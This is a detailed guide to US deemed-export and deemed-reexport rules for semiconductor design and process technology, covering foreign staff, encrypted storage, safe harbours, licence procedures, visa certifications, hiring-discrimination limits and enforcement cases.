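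A Chinese national who read a chip design file in California can still go home with what she remembers, because US law already counted her reading it as an export to China. But explaining the design aloud to a former classmate in Shenzhen is a release. No exclusion covers it, because a deemed export happens only in the United States, and a deemed reexport requires the listener to come from a country other than the one where the conversation takes place.

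Companies with offices in China also have to watch software licence keys, the codes that let a customer run a program. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) puts keys under the same classification as the software they unlock, and lists keys for chip-design tools among those affected. If a Shanghai office uses a 3D001 simulator, renewing its key needs the same authorisation as sending the program. An export licence that covers the program also covers its key.

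Remote access is a separate matter, because a student who logs in from Beijing to train a model on a US university's cluster receives computing power but no chip technology.

### Shared repositories and cloud storage

Chip teams usually keep their RTL code in a shared repository. With Git, the most common version-control system, cloning a repository normally copies its whole history. An engineer who makes one clone in Shenzhen can therefore export several generations of a design, including files that the team deleted years ago. A company can avoid this by keeping controlled designs in a separate repository that the Shenzhen office cannot access.

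Storing files with a cloud provider can also be an export if the provider's servers are abroad. Section 734.18(a)(5) makes an exception for encrypted files. Sending, taking or storing technology or software is not an export, reexport or transfer if it meets four conditions:

1. It is unclassified.
2. End-to-end encryption protects it.
3. The encryption meets the US government standard FIPS 140-2 or its successors and follows official guidance on managing keys, or is at least as effective.
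4. Nobody intentionally stores it in a Country Group D:5 country, such as China.

Encryption is end-to-end only if the data stays unreadable from the sender to the recipient and no third party receives the means to decrypt it. Each side may decrypt the data inside its own security boundary, such as a company network, if that boundary lies within one country. The sender and recipient may be the same person, so the exception also covers a company that stores its own files.

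A company that encrypts a 3E001 layout before uploading it, and keeps the key to itself, can store the file on servers in Ireland or Singapore without exporting it. The provider's administrators can access the encrypted file, but that access is not a release. This exception does not apply if the provider holds the key, however strong the encryption is. Many code-hosting services have to read files to search them or run tests, so the location of their servers matters.

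Storing the data in China fails the fourth condition even if the provider has no decryption key. Data passing through the internet does not count as stored, so an encrypted email may cross a Chinese network.

The exception covers sending and storing an encrypted file but not opening it. If an employer sends such a file to an engineer in Shenzhen and she decrypts it on her own screen, the sending is not an export, but the decryption is a release to her, and § 734.15(b) requires the same authorisation for it as for an export. The regional-stability exclusion does not apply, because the release is neither in the United States nor to a national of a third country.

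The answer is less certain for an American engineer in Shenzhen. A release requires a foreign person, so reading the file alone in her hotel is not a release. But her laptop now holds an unsecured, decrypted copy in a D:5 country. A company without a licence for China should not let staff take the file there.

### Deemed reexports

Foreign companies face a version of the deemed export rule when they hold US-controlled technology. Suppose an American chip company sends an AI chip design file to a partner's design centre in Taipei. A Taiwanese engineer can open it there without a further reexport, because the file is already in her country. If an Indian or Chinese colleague opens it, § 734.14 treats the release as a deemed reexport to that colleague's country.

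Because of the regional-stability exclusion, the centre needs no licence under that control for either colleague. The anti-terrorism control still applies to an Iranian colleague, and a national-security control may apply to a Chinese colleague if the centre also holds the design of a 3E002 core. In those cases the centre needs a licence unless one of the safe harbours in § 734.20 applies.

The same analysis applies in Cambridge or Haifa if the centre was entitled to receive the file. An Israeli centre should check this in the current text of the rules. Israel is in Country Group D:4, and it was exempt from the June 2026 rule for 3A090.b technology only because it is also in Group A:6.

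### Designs made outside the United States

A deemed reexport involves only technology that is subject to the EAR. A file of US origin stays subject to the EAR wherever it goes. Designs that a foreign centre's own engineers produce can also be subject to the EAR, and the advanced computing foreign direct product rule, in § 734.9(h), covers many of them. The rule applies to foreign-made items that are the direct product of certain US technology or software, including software under 3D991, which covers common chip-design tools.

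In the August 2026 text, a foreign design is subject to the EAR if it meets three conditions:

1. It is 3E001 technology for a 3A090 chip, or 4E001 technology for a 4A090 computer.
2. Its makers produced it directly with listed software or technology that is subject to the EAR, or in a plant that is itself a product of such technology.
3. The company knows that it is going to any location worldwide.

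A Taiwanese team that lays out a 3A090 chip with American tools will normally meet all three conditions. The layout of a small gaming chip does not meet the first. The third condition matched the worldwide licence requirement that BIS has since replaced. In the same November rule, BIS also amended part 734 and may have narrowed the condition, which would take some foreign designs outside the EAR, so a foreign employer should read the current § 734.9(h)(2).

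Some other direct product rules apply only to particular destinations. The one for Iran, § 734.9(j), extends to listed technology well below the AI chip thresholds, such as a 3E991 design, if the company knows the technology is going to Iran. It is unclear whether showing such a design to an Iranian employee in Cambridge meets that test. The release is a deemed reexport to Iran only if the design is already subject to the EAR, but this rule makes the design subject to the EAR only if it is going to Iran.

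A foreign design can also fall under the EAR if it contains controlled US technology. The usual threshold is US content worth more than 25% of the design's value, or more than 10% for embargoed and terrorism-supporting countries. A company must send BIS a one-time report before relying on these limits for technology. Foreign encryption technology is always covered if it contains any 5E002 technology from the United States. A design below the limits is still covered if the direct product rule applies.

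### The safe harbours in § 734.20

BIS first published these safe harbours as guidance in October 2013 and moved them into the EAR in 2016, according to BIS's *Deemed Reexport Guidance*. A release that fits any of the three is not a deemed reexport, so no reason for control applies to it. All three require the foreign company itself to be authorised to hold the technology, because it has a licence, qualifies for a licence exception or does not need a licence.

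**Nationals of countries that could receive the file anyway.** Under paragraph (a), the company must know that the United States would allow the technology to be exported without an individual licence to the employee's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. On this basis, a British centre can show a 3E002 core design to a Canadian engineer, because national-security controls do not require a licence for Canada.

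Paragraph (b) covers permanent and regular employees who are not on a restricted-party list and are nationals "exclusively" of countries in Country Group A:5. The release must take place in one of those countries or the United States. A German engineer in Cambridge qualifies, but the same engineer in Taipei or Haifa does not, because Taiwan and Israel are outside A:5. An engineer who has become French but kept Lebanese citizenship does not qualify either, even though the usual test would count her as French. Her employer may still be able to use paragraph (a), under which only the most recent citizenship counts.

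Paragraph (c) covers everyone else and has the same conditions on employment and restricted parties. The release must take place in the United States or in a country where the company is located or operates, and the company must have effective procedures against diversion. The release must also meet one of six further conditions. One is that the host government has given the employee a security clearance. Four cover British, Canadian, Australian and Dutch companies that follow their countries' arrangements under the US arms-export rules.

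The remaining condition is open to companies in any country. The company must:

- screen the employee and obtain a confidentiality agreement
- check for "substantive contacts" with D:5 countries
- keep a written technology security plan
- keep the screening records for five years or for as long as the employee stays, whichever is longer
- show the plan and the records to BIS on request

Under paragraph (c), nationality alone does not bar anyone, but an employee with substantive contacts with a D:5 country is presumed to be a diversion risk unless BIS decides otherwise. These contacts include regular travel to the country, a home or salary there, business relationships, and recent or continuing contact with its nationals. Read literally, contact with nationals could include a Chinese engineer's weekly calls to her parents, so the paragraph probably helps fewer Chinese staff than its statement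 about nationality suggests.

A permanent and regular employee is someone whose job lasts at least a year, or a contractor who works long-term and full-time for that company alone, on its premises or wherever it assigns them. The control on model weights reused this definition. A staffing agency that supplied the contractor may not see controlled technology without its own authorisation. A six-month intern or a consultant with two clients does not qualify under paragraphs (b) or (c), but either can qualify under paragraph (a), which sets no employment test.

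The safe harbours can leave a foreign employer freer than an American one. A company in California needs a licence to let a Chinese engineer work on a 3E002 core, but a British company that lawfully holds the same design may be able to show it to a Chinese employee who passes the screening. The wording of paragraph (c) does not exclude Iranians either, so an Iranian engineer in Cambridge with no continuing ties to Iran could see an AI chip design that an employer would need a BIS licence to show her in Texas. A British subsidiary of an American company would first have to check the Treasury Department's separate sanctions on Iran, because § 734.20 does not override them. Local law also applies, so a British employer that screens staff for ties to China must comply with British discrimination law.

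## Working out whether a particular person needs a licence

An employer in the United States cannot use the safe harbours in § 734.20, because they apply only to deemed reexports. It has to check each licence requirement separately for each person and each file.

### The procedure

1. Is the person a foreign person? Under § 772.1, US citizens, green card holders and protected individuals are not. For them, go straight to step 8.
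2. Which country counts? Use the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency (§ 734.13(b)).
3. Is the material technology or source code that is subject to the EAR? Published information (§ 734.7) and the results of fundamental research (§ 734.8) are not. Showing someone hardware or object code is not a deemed export (§ 734.13(a)(2)). If the answer is no, the person may see the material.
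4. What is its ECCN? Classify each file separately, since one project can hold files under several entries.
5. Which reasons for control apply to that country? Look up the entry's columns in the Country Chart, then read any section the entry refers to by number, because the chart leaves out some requirements, including the one for AI chips. Check the embargoes and sanctions in part 746 as well.
6. Does each of those requirements exclude deemed exports? Cross out only the requirements that the exclusion names.
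7. Does a licence exception, general licence or grandfather clause cover whatever is left?
8. Is the person, or an organisation they still work for, on a restricted-party list in part 744? Does the employer know of a prohibited end use?

The employer needs a licence if any requirement is left after step 7, or if step 8 adds one.

At step 1, a pending green card application does not stop someone from being a foreign person, and Chinese and Indian engineers often wait years for approval. Temporary protected status, which lets people stay in the United States because of war or disaster at home, does not change the result either. The statute that defines protected individuals, 8 U.S.C. 1324b(a)(3), also excludes people who wait too long to apply for citizenship. That exclusion does not affect green card holders, because § 772.1 lists permanent residents separately.

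Overseas offices need to take more care at step 3. According to A&O Shearman, the November rule kept the worldwide scope of the advanced computing direct product rule in § 734.9(h). A 3A090 chip design that a Taiwanese team lays out with American tools is therefore still subject to the EAR, wherever the company intends to send it.

Step 7 rarely helps nationals of the most heavily sanctioned countries. Section 740.2(a)(6) of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exceptions* (text of 7 December 2025) bars every licence exception for Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria unless part 746 specifically allows it. Section 740.2 also bars exceptions for any transaction involving a party on the Unverified List, which names foreign parties whose legitimacy BIS could not confirm. No exception overrides an order denying someone export privileges. Such an order can also name a US citizen, so step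 8 applies even to people who are not foreign persons.

### Seven people and three kinds of material

The table assumes that everyone is in the United States, was hired after 6 September 2024 and is not on a restricted list. The files are unpublished and did not come from fundamental research. The 3A090 file contains design technology for a data-centre processor, the 3E905 file is a recipe for making gate-all-around transistors, and the 3E002 file is the design of a core that the company also uses in gaming cards.

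The table uses the text of § 742.6 in the eCFR as of 8 June 2026, and the text of §§ 742.4 and 742.8 as of 17 January 2026. A question mark means the answer depends on unclear wording or text that BIS may have changed since.

| Person | 3A090 design technology | 3E905 process technology | 3E002 core technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen on an H-1B work visa | No licence (?): § 742.6(a)(6)(iv) | Licence: § 742.6(a)(10)(i) | Licence (?): § 742.4(a), NS Column 1 |
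| Iranian citizen on a student visa | Licence: § 742.8 | Licence: § 742.8 | Licence: § 742.8 |
| Iranian-born Canadian citizen | No licence: § 742.6(a)(6)(iv) | No licence: § 742.6(a)(10)(ii)(B)(1) | No licence: § 742.4(a), Canada exempt |
| Iranian citizen with a US green card | No licence: § 772.1 | No licence: § 772.1 | No licence: § 772.1 |
| Russian citizen on a work visa | No licence (?): §§ 742.6(a)(6)(iv) and 746.8(a)(1) | Licence: § 742.6(a)(10)(i) | Licence (?): § 742.4(a), NS Column 1 |
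| Indian citizen on a work visa | No licence: § 742.6(a)(6)(iv) | No licence: § 742.6(a)(10)(ii)(B)(1) | Exception TSR (?): § 740.6, otherwise a licence under § 742.4(a) |
| Syrian admitted to the US as a refugee | No licence: § 772.1 | No licence: § 772.1 | No licence: § 772.1 |

The 3A090 column has question marks because the November rule may have changed the exclusion for staff. If BIS removed it, the Chinese and Russian engineers would both need a licence. The Canadian and Indian engineers would not, because neither country is on A&O Shearman's list of destinations for the amended rule.

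The 3E002 column has question marks because 3E002 overlaps with 3E001 and it is unclear which graphics cores 3E002 covers. Neither point affects the Iranian student, since the anti-terrorism control applies under either entry. The third step is the most likely to help that student, if the laboratory is free to publish its work.

The general licence would cover the Chinese engineer and the Russian engineer if they had already been employed on 6 September 2024, and their entries in the 3E905 column would then change.

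The refugee row in the table covers only people whom the United States itself admitted as refugees. A Syrian engineer who has refugee status in Germany and comes to Texas on a work visa is not a protected individual under US law, so the employer has to establish whether the German status is a permanent residency. If it is, the engineer counts as German. Otherwise the engineer counts as Syrian, and § 746.9 requires a licence for all three files.

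The other is the Iranian-born Canadian. An Iranian with only a temporary work permit in Canada still counts as Iranian for this purpose, however long they have lived there.

### Russian nationals

Section 746.8 requires a licence to send anything on the control list to Russia or Belarus, including ordinary chip designs under 3E991, but it excludes deemed exports and deemed reexports. The section therefore does not put a Russian engineer in the same position as an Iranian one. BIS wrote the exclusion into § 746.8(a)(1) when it created the section in February 2022, eight months before it excluded staff from the AI chip control. BIS has amended the section many times since, so an employer should check that the exclusion is still in the current eCFR.

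Because of the exclusion, part 746 adds nothing to the ordinary controls for a Russian engineer working in the United States. The engineer may see a 3A090 or 3E991 design without a licence, as a Chinese colleague may. The employer still needs a licence to show the engineer the other two files in the table, because national-security controls apply to Russia and Russia is in both D:1 and D:5. If the employer emails the 3A090 design to a contractor in Moscow, it needs a licence under both § 742.6 and § 746.8.

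The neighbouring section on Syria, § 746.9, does the opposite and expressly requires a licence to release listed technology to Syrian nationals. BIS therefore considered foreign staff in both sections and treated them differently. The most likely reason is again timing, because the restrictions on Syrian nationals were long-standing by 2022, while § 746.8 was new.

Russians also keep access to some licence exceptions that Iranians lose. For Russia and Belarus, § 740.2(a)(6) removes the exceptions only when the sanctions themselves require the licence, and § 746.8 does not require one for deemed exports. An employer can therefore still consider License Exception ENC before showing a Russian engineer ordinary encryption technology. This doesn't help with the 3E002 core, because TSR does not cover Russia. The Bureau of Industry and Security described the restriction more broadly in an April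 2024 rule, which named Russia alongside Cuba, Iran and Syria as a country for which §§ 740.2 and 746 remove eligibility.

Step 8 needs particular attention for Russians who still hold a post in Russia. BIS has put many Russian institutes and companies on the Entity List, and a visiting researcher on leave from one of them may be receiving the technology on its behalf. Having studied at a listed institute is not the same as working for it.

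### A newer passport from a friendlier country

Suppose an engineer was born in Moscow, became a French citizen in 2022 and kept her Russian passport. She works in California on a temporary visa. Under § 734.13(b) she counts as French, because that is her more recent citizenship. Her employer may show her the gate-all-around recipe without a licence, since § 742.6(a)(10)(ii)(B)(1) also refers to a person's most recent citizenship. It may show her the 3E002 core under TSR once she has given the written assurance. The employer would need a licence to show either one to a colleague with only a Russian passport. If the engineer renewed her Russian passport in 2025, she would still count as French, because she has had Russian citizenship since birth.

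On the wording of § 734.13(b), a new citizenship counts however easily it was obtained. Some Caribbean states grant citizenship in return for an investment, and a Chinese engineer who obtained one of these passports last year is no longer treated as Chinese for deemed-export purposes. BIS has said that it looks at a person's stronger ties when their status is uncertain, but a valid new citizenship leaves little uncertainty, so an employer may rely on the new passport. The employer should be more careful if the engineer has never lived in the new country and still works part-time for a Chinese company, because those facts could suggest that the technology is going to China. If the employer knows that she will pass the design on, the passport does not protect the employer, because General Prohibition Ten forbids proceeding with a transaction knowing that a violation is about to occur.

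People who acquired both citizenships at birth are much harder to place. A child born in Toronto to an Iranian father is usually Canadian by birthplace and Iranian by descent, so neither citizenship is more recent, and § 734.13(b) has no tie-break. The outcome matters because a Canadian may see all three files in the table without a licence, while an Iranian needs a licence to see any of them.

BIS uses the most recent status because it reasoned that people declare an affiliation when they take a new citizenship. Someone who grew up in Toronto and never applied for an Iranian passport has not declared one with Iran. That is a good argument for treating them as Canadian, but it is not in the regulation. The employer should ask BIS for an advisory opinion under § 748.3(c) and describe the engineer's family, professional and financial ties in the request.

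People can also acquire a citizenship they did not choose. Russia treated most residents of Crimea as its citizens after it annexed the region in 2014, so a Ukrainian engineer from Sevastopol may hold a newer Russian passport. Read literally, § 734.13(b) makes this engineer Russian. The United States does not recognise the annexation, and BIS might well disregard a citizenship based on it, but the section does not address this case. For 3A090 technology, the answer is probably the same either way. For the other two files, the employer should ask BIS first.

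A US citizen who also holds another citizenship, such as Iranian, is not a foreign person, so only the check of restricted lists remains after step 1.

### One project with all three kinds of technology

A company is designing an AI processor for a 2-nanometre factory and hires a Chinese engineer on an H-1B visa in 2025. Her job is to adjust the chip's design to suit the factory's transistors. She asks for three files:

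- The RTL code for the network that feeds the processor's cores is 3E001 technology for a 3A090 chip, and she may see it.
- The design of the cores is the same one the company uses in its gaming cards. It probably falls under 3E002, and she needs a licence.
- The factory's etching recipe falls under 3E905, and she needs a licence that BIS presumes it will deny.

The company has to classify each part of the project separately. If it labelled everything "3E001 for 3A090", the company would release the core and the recipe to her without authorisation, and if it treated everything as 3E905, it would keep her from the network code, which she may lawfully read.

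The company should treat the recipe as 3E905. Someone on the team might argue that it belongs under 3E001 for 3A090, because the processor could not reach its performance density without the newest transistors. That argument has some basis in how the EAR define "required" technology, and accepting it would let every Chinese engineer see the recipe. But BIS wrote 3E905 specifically for this process technology and set stricter rules for Chinese staff, so it is unlikely to accept a classification that cancels those rules for the most powerful chips.

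Documents that combine the three cause problems more often than the files themselves. A slide deck for a design review might show the network's layout, a diagram of the core's multipliers and a table of etching times. Showing her the deck releases all three, so the company needs authorisation for each. Alternatively, it can give her a version with only the network slides. What colleagues tell her in the meeting can also release the technology, so the same limits apply.

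The company could apply for a licence for the core alone. BIS generally approves licences for Chinese civil users to receive items controlled for national security, and she can do much of her job with the factory's process design kit, most of which the control list exempts. Including the recipe would add the item BIS is most likely to refuse.

If the processor also has strong encryption, the company may need License Exception ENC for the national-security control on 5E002 technology. In January 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security said that exporters may not use ENC for encrypted chips and computers that meet the AI chip thresholds. That answer covered only goods, but the December 2025 text of § 740.2(a)(9)(ii) also lists the related 5E002 technology, and ENC is not among the exceptions it leaves open for destinations in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. The provision does not exclude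 deemed exports, so, read literally, it requires a licence for the Chinese engineer to see the design, even though she would not need one for the same design without the encryption.

BIS may not have intended this, because the regional-stability exclusion covers 5E002 technology for AI chips and would do little for Chinese staff if the national-security control still required a licence. The November rule also amended part 740, so the company should read the current § 740.2(a)(9) and, if the wording is the same, ask BIS before giving her the file.

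## Licences, hiring and penalties

The Chinese engineer hired in 2025 can start on the network code immediately, but her employer needs a licence from BIS before she opens the design of the shared core.

### The application

Employers apply through SNAP-R, the online system that exporters also use for shipments, and enter the engineer on the form in place of the foreign customer. In its guidelines for foreign nationals, BIS asks for a letter of explanation and a résumé that together give the engineer's date and place of birth, citizenship, passport and visa details, education, past employers and publications.

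The letter also gives the technology's ECCN, the performance it makes possible, its form (files, drawings or spoken instruction) and what the engineer will do with it. The employer explains how it will keep her away from other controlled files. Reviewers at other agencies see only what is in the application, so they need a specific description such as "RTL code for the vector unit of core X, for use in verification", not just "chip design data".

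A licence covers only the person and the technology it describes. If the company applies for the current core alone, it will probably have to apply again when work on the next version starts, so it helps to describe planned versions in the first application. Licences normally last four years, and BIS can attach conditions, such as a limit on the technology's performance. If the engineer moves to another company, the new employer needs its own licence. If she gets a green card, no employer needs a licence for her.

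### Who decides, and how long it takes

BIS leads the review of licence applications, with the Defense, Energy and State Departments also taking part. For exports to China, the licensing officer first checks that the application is complete and then validates every party's name and address (Commerce Department OIG, 2024). BIS has nine days to refer an application to the other departments, which then have 30 days to make a recommendation.

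If the agencies disagree, the case goes to an interagency Operating Committee. According to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023*, the committee reviewed 614 cases that year, under 2% of all applications, and 45 of them went to a panel of assistant secretaries. The government is supposed to decide an application or refer it to the President within 90 days, but that limit excludes some delays, such as the time BIS spends waiting for the applicant to answer a question.

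| Period | Applications processed | Average time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2022, China-related only | Not given | About 77 days | 69.9% approved |
| Fiscal 2023, all | 37,943 | 38 days | 85% approved, 13% returned without action, 2% denied |
| Calendar 2025, all | About 30,500 | 62 days | Not given |

The China figures come from congressional testimony that Shepardson reported for Reuters, and the 2025 figures come from BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*. All of them combine shipments with deemed exports. When BIS marks an application "returned without action", it is often because the application is incomplete or no licence is needed. If a company applied to let a Chinese engineer see only 3A090 design files, BIS would probably return the application because no licence is needed.

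Most of the increase in average processing time came before the current administration, since the average had already reached 60 days in 2024. Critics still blame the administration for the slowdown. A July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) said the Commerce Department had lost roughly 20% of its staff and that BIS was holding routine applications indefinitely. The average would not reflect a growing backlog, because it counts only applications that BIS has finished processing.

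A survey by the US-China Business Council, a trade association, suggests that there is a backlog of licence applications. *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (Zheng, 2026) found that 66% of the companies had applications that had been pending for at least three months, and 31% had some pending for one to two years. Delays in deemed export licences troubled 35%, and companies described rejections they thought unjustified and difficulty recruiting foreign staff. The 35% figure appears to be based on 20 answers, which would mean seven companies. The companies surveyed belong to an association that lobbies for easier trade with China, so the survey is better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is.

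BIS no longer gives a separate count of deemed exports in its annual report. Its *Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2002* counted 1,016 cases, down from 1,026 the year before, and attributed the fall to companies hiring fewer foreign nationals. If the number were still about 1,000, deemed exports would make up roughly 3% of applications. Chinese nationals have long been the largest group. BIS gives a breakdown by nationality in separate tables, *Statistics of Deemed Export Licensing 2018-2022*.

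Asking BIS to classify a file can take longer than getting a licence. In fiscal 2023, BIS took 201 days on average to answer a classification request. An employer unsure how a core design is classified may therefore do better to assume that 3E002 applies and apply for a licence straight away.

### Exceptions that replace a licence

An employer can use a licence exception on the day it confirms that the conditions are met, without waiting for a licence. Three exceptions can cover staff who work on chips or computers, in addition to License Exception ENC for encryption. The terms of TSR and APP come from the December 2025 text of BIS's *Part 740*.

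| Exception | Whose nationals | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| TSR (technology and software under restriction) | Country Group B, except Sudan and Ukraine | National security is the only reason a licence is needed; the entry allows TSR; the employee signs an assurance |
| STA (strategic trade authorization) | Allies in Country Group A:5, and some other partners for certain entries | The employer gives written notice of the limits on further release |
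| APP (computers) | Most countries, including China | Ordinary computer technology within set performance limits; a valid visa, if the person needs one |

If the Indian engineer sees the 3E002 core under TSR, her written assurance has to name Country Groups D:1, E:1 and E:2 and also cover exports to those countries of certain products made with the technology. The employer does not have to report such releases to BIS. A Ukrainian colleague cannot use TSR and needs another exception or a licence.

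STA is broader for close allies. For nationals of A:5 countries, it can overcome six reasons for control, including national security and regional stability, according to BIS's *Proposed Enhancements and Simplification of License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA)* (2023). The exception already covered deemed exports then, but exporters kept asking whether it did. BIS also said companies underused it. In fiscal 2022, 10% of the licence applications BIS reviewed were for transactions STA could have covered.

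APP is the only one of the three exceptions open to Chinese nationals, but section 740.2(a)(9)(ii) allows only a few exceptions for AI chip and server technology going to China, and APP, TSR and STA are not among them. For ordinary computers, APP sets separate limits for development and production technology and for "use" technology. It does not cover anyone whose visa status has expired, so an engineer who misses a renewal can lose access to the files.

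These exceptions do not cover Iranian or North Korean employees. Their countries are not in Group B or A:5, and anti-terrorism is not one of the six reasons for control that STA can overcome. Even if an exception did fit, § 740.2(a)(6) would usually block its use for a sanctioned country. The employer has to apply for an individual licence or keep the technology away from the employee.

### A control plan for a mixed team

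A technology control plan is a written set of rules about who may see which files and how the company enforces them. The EAR do not require every employer to have one, but BIS expects licence applicants to explain their safeguards, and they usually do so with a plan. A plan works best when the company sorts its files by licence requirement before it sorts its people.

For the company with the 2-nanometre AI processor, four repositories would be enough:

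| Repository | Contents | Who can open it without an individual licence |
|---|---|---|
| General | Published material, compiled programs | Everyone |
| AI chip | On-chip network, other 3E001 technology for the 3A090 chip | Everyone except nationals of Iran, North Korea, Syria and Cuba |
| Cores | 3E002 designs shared with gaming cards | Nationals of Canada, the UK and Australia; staff covered by TSR or STA |
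| Process | 3E905 recipes | Nationals of countries outside D:1 and D:5, except those under anti-terrorism or embargo rules; Chinese staff covered by the general licence |

Staff who are not foreign persons can open all four. The "AI chip" row assumes that the November rule left the exclusion for staff in place. An Iranian engineer also needs a licence for unpublished 3E991 designs, so those do not belong in the general repository.

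The company should control access with groups named after the files, such as "cores-read", rather than nationalities. An export compliance officer decides who joins each group and keeps the citizenship records. Engineering managers see only who has access, so they have no reason to ask colleagues about their passports.

Controlled material also appears outside the repositories. Build logs can contain fragments of source code, and an internal search engine may show a preview of a file that the reader cannot open. An AI coding assistant that has indexed every repository could quote the core's RTL code to someone in the general group. If that person reads it, the company has released the technology to them, even though a program supplied the text. Search tools and assistants therefore need the same access groups as the files.

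Each meeting needs a person in charge who knows which groups the participants are in. A design review that covers both the network and the core is simplest to run as two sessions, the first on the network with everyone and the second on the core with the smaller group. Recordings, transcripts and chat threads should be stored in the same repository as the slides. If someone in the open session asks a question that can't be answered without discussing the core design, it should be answered in the second session.

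The company should keep its classifications, licences, TSR assurances and STA notices, along with logs of who opened which files. The general retention period in part 762 of the EAR is five years. Access that nobody used is not a release, so a company that finds a folder open to the wrong group can use the logs to check whether a violation occurred or only the folder's permissions were wrong.

Someone also has to update the groups when a licence expires, an employee becomes a permanent resident or takes a new citizenship, or a visiting researcher returns to a listed university. BIS can also send a single company an "is-informed" letter, a notice that specified transfers need a licence even if the published rules would allow them without one. Of the companies that answered Zheng's question about export challenges, 38% complained about the growing use of such non-standard tools. A company that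 receives a letter should check whether it covers foreign staff, because an exclusion in § 742.6 does not necessarily limit the letter's requirements.

### The visa petition

Many employers first meet the deemed export rule on Form I-129, the petition they file with US Citizenship and Immigration Services to employ a foreign worker. Since February 2011, Part 6 of the form has required a certification about controlled technology for four types of visa: H-1B, H-1B1, L-1 and O-1A. The employer states that it has reviewed the EAR and the arms-export rules, and then ticks one of two boxes:

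1. It does not need a licence to release the technology the worker will have access to.
2. It needs a licence, and it will keep the worker away from the technology until it has one.

The employer signs the form under penalty of perjury, so someone has to classify the files for the job before the petition is filed. The employer ticks the first box if the Chinese engineer will work only on the network code, and the second if her job includes the core. In the second case she can still start work, as long as she stays out of the core repository.

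A chip company can employ a Chinese graduate on a student visa, for practical training after a degree, without filing an I-129 petition. The deemed export rule still applies from the first day, but the company may not discover the problem until it files for an H-1B visa a year or two later. By then it may already have released the core design to the graduate, and ticking the second box on the form covers only future releases.

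The certification also reflects the job and the law as they stood on the day of signing. If the engineer moves from the network team to the core team, or BIS amends an exclusion, the employer has to reassess whether a licence is required, even though the visa is still valid.

### What an employer may ask

Employers worried about export rules sometimes advertise for "US citizens only", which is usually illegal. Under 8 U.S.C. 1324b, an employer may not refuse to hire citizens, refugees, people granted asylum or most green card holders because of their citizenship status, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. The EAR do not require it, because they treat all these people as they treat US citizens.

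The employer still needs some information about the employee. BIS's old *Entity List FAQs* include a question from an exporter who believed that equal-employment rules forbade asking for an employee's citizenship and country of origin, which licence applications require. A fact sheet published by the Justice Department in April 2023 confirmed that employers may ask for what they need to decide whether a licence is necessary. It advised them to keep that assessment separate from Form I-9, which every new employee completes to show permission to work.

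A company can ask every candidate the same yes-or-no question: are you a US citizen or national, a green card holder, a refugee or a person granted asylum? Those who answer yes need no further export questions about citizenship. Those who answer no can then give their most recent citizenship or permanent residency. The licence application requires place of birth, but the company can wait to ask for it until it knows that it has to apply.

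General Motors combined its export checks with its I-9 process. The Justice Department found that the company had required green card holders to show an unexpired foreign passport as a condition of employment, although green card holders need no export licence and may not have such a passport. General Motors settled in April 2023 for $365,000 in civil penalties and agreed to separate the two processes.

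The case against SpaceX was much larger and ended without a ruling on the facts. In August 2023 the Justice Department alleged that, from September 2018 to May 2022, the company had discouraged refugees and asylees from applying and had refused to consider or hire them. The department cited job advertisements and public statements by Elon Musk, including a 2020 post saying that US law required at least a green card to work there, although the arms-export rules that govern rockets have no such requirement.

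SpaceX sued in a federal court in Texas, arguing that the administrative judge assigned to the case held office unconstitutionally. In November 2023 the court halted the administrative proceedings while it considered the argument. The department moved to drop the case in February 2025, after the change of administration, and gave up the right to bring the same claims again. The dismissal did not change the statute, so another employer that excludes refugees faces the same legal risk, though it may think prosecution is less likely.

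Section 1324b does not protect visa holders from discrimination based on citizenship status, so a company may decline to hire a Chinese citizen on a student visa for a gate-all-around process job that needs a licence it does not expect to get. But the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers with 15 or more staff from discriminating by national origin, whatever the applicant's citizenship. A chip designer that refuses every Chinese applicant for work on 3A090 files would struggle to justify this under the EAR, at least while the exclusion is in force. Rejecting people born in China who are now Canadian would be harder still to defend.

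### What a violation can cost

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a wilful violation is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. BIS can also impose civil penalties without proving that the company knew it was breaking the rules. In 2025 the civil maximum was $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was higher. BIS fined Hallewell Ventures $374,474 over one aircraft that went from the Maldives to Russia.

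The "twice the value" rule produces the large penalties. Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million for unlicensed reexports. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) notes that this was the maximum, twice the value of the goods. An employer that shows a file to its own engineer has sold nothing, so the fixed sum is likely to matter more. The total can still be large, because BIS can charge each release separately. BIS can also bar a company from exporting, which could hurt a chip company far more than a fine.

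If a company discovers a violation and voluntarily discloses it, BIS takes the disclosure into account when setting the penalty. Since 2023, BIS has also treated a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as an aggravating factor.

### Deemed export cases

The clearest example from the chip and electronics industry is Intevac, an equipment maker in Santa Clara, California, which paid $115,000 in 2014 to settle allegations by BIS. BIS alleged that in 2007 the company had released 3E001 technology, which was under national-security controls, to a Russian employee at its own premises. The technology included drawings and blueprints for parts. According to BIS, the releases continued after the company learned it needed a licence. The settlement also covered technology sent to Intevac's subsidiary in China.

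Ten years earlier, Lattice Semiconductor, an Oregon maker of programmable chips, had paid $560,000. BIS alleged that it had exported chips and technical data to China and released controlled technology to Chinese nationals. New Focus, a California maker of optical components, paid $200,000 in the same year. It had shipped amplifiers abroad without licences and, according to BIS, exposed two Iranian employees and one Chinese employee to controlled manufacturing technology. Each settlement also covered ordinary exports, so the sums are a poor guide to the penalty for a deemed export alone.

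General Motors paid more than three times as much for asking green card holders for too many documents as Intevac paid for giving a Russian engineer files it should not have shared. The penalties came from different agencies under different laws, but they show that over-screening also carries legal risk for employers.

Prison sentences are rarer still, and the best-known one came under the arms-export rules. John Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, gave a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student access to data from a US Air Force project on drones. A university export officer had warned him, which helped prosecutors show that he had acted wilfully. A jury convicted him in 2008, and he received a four-year sentence.

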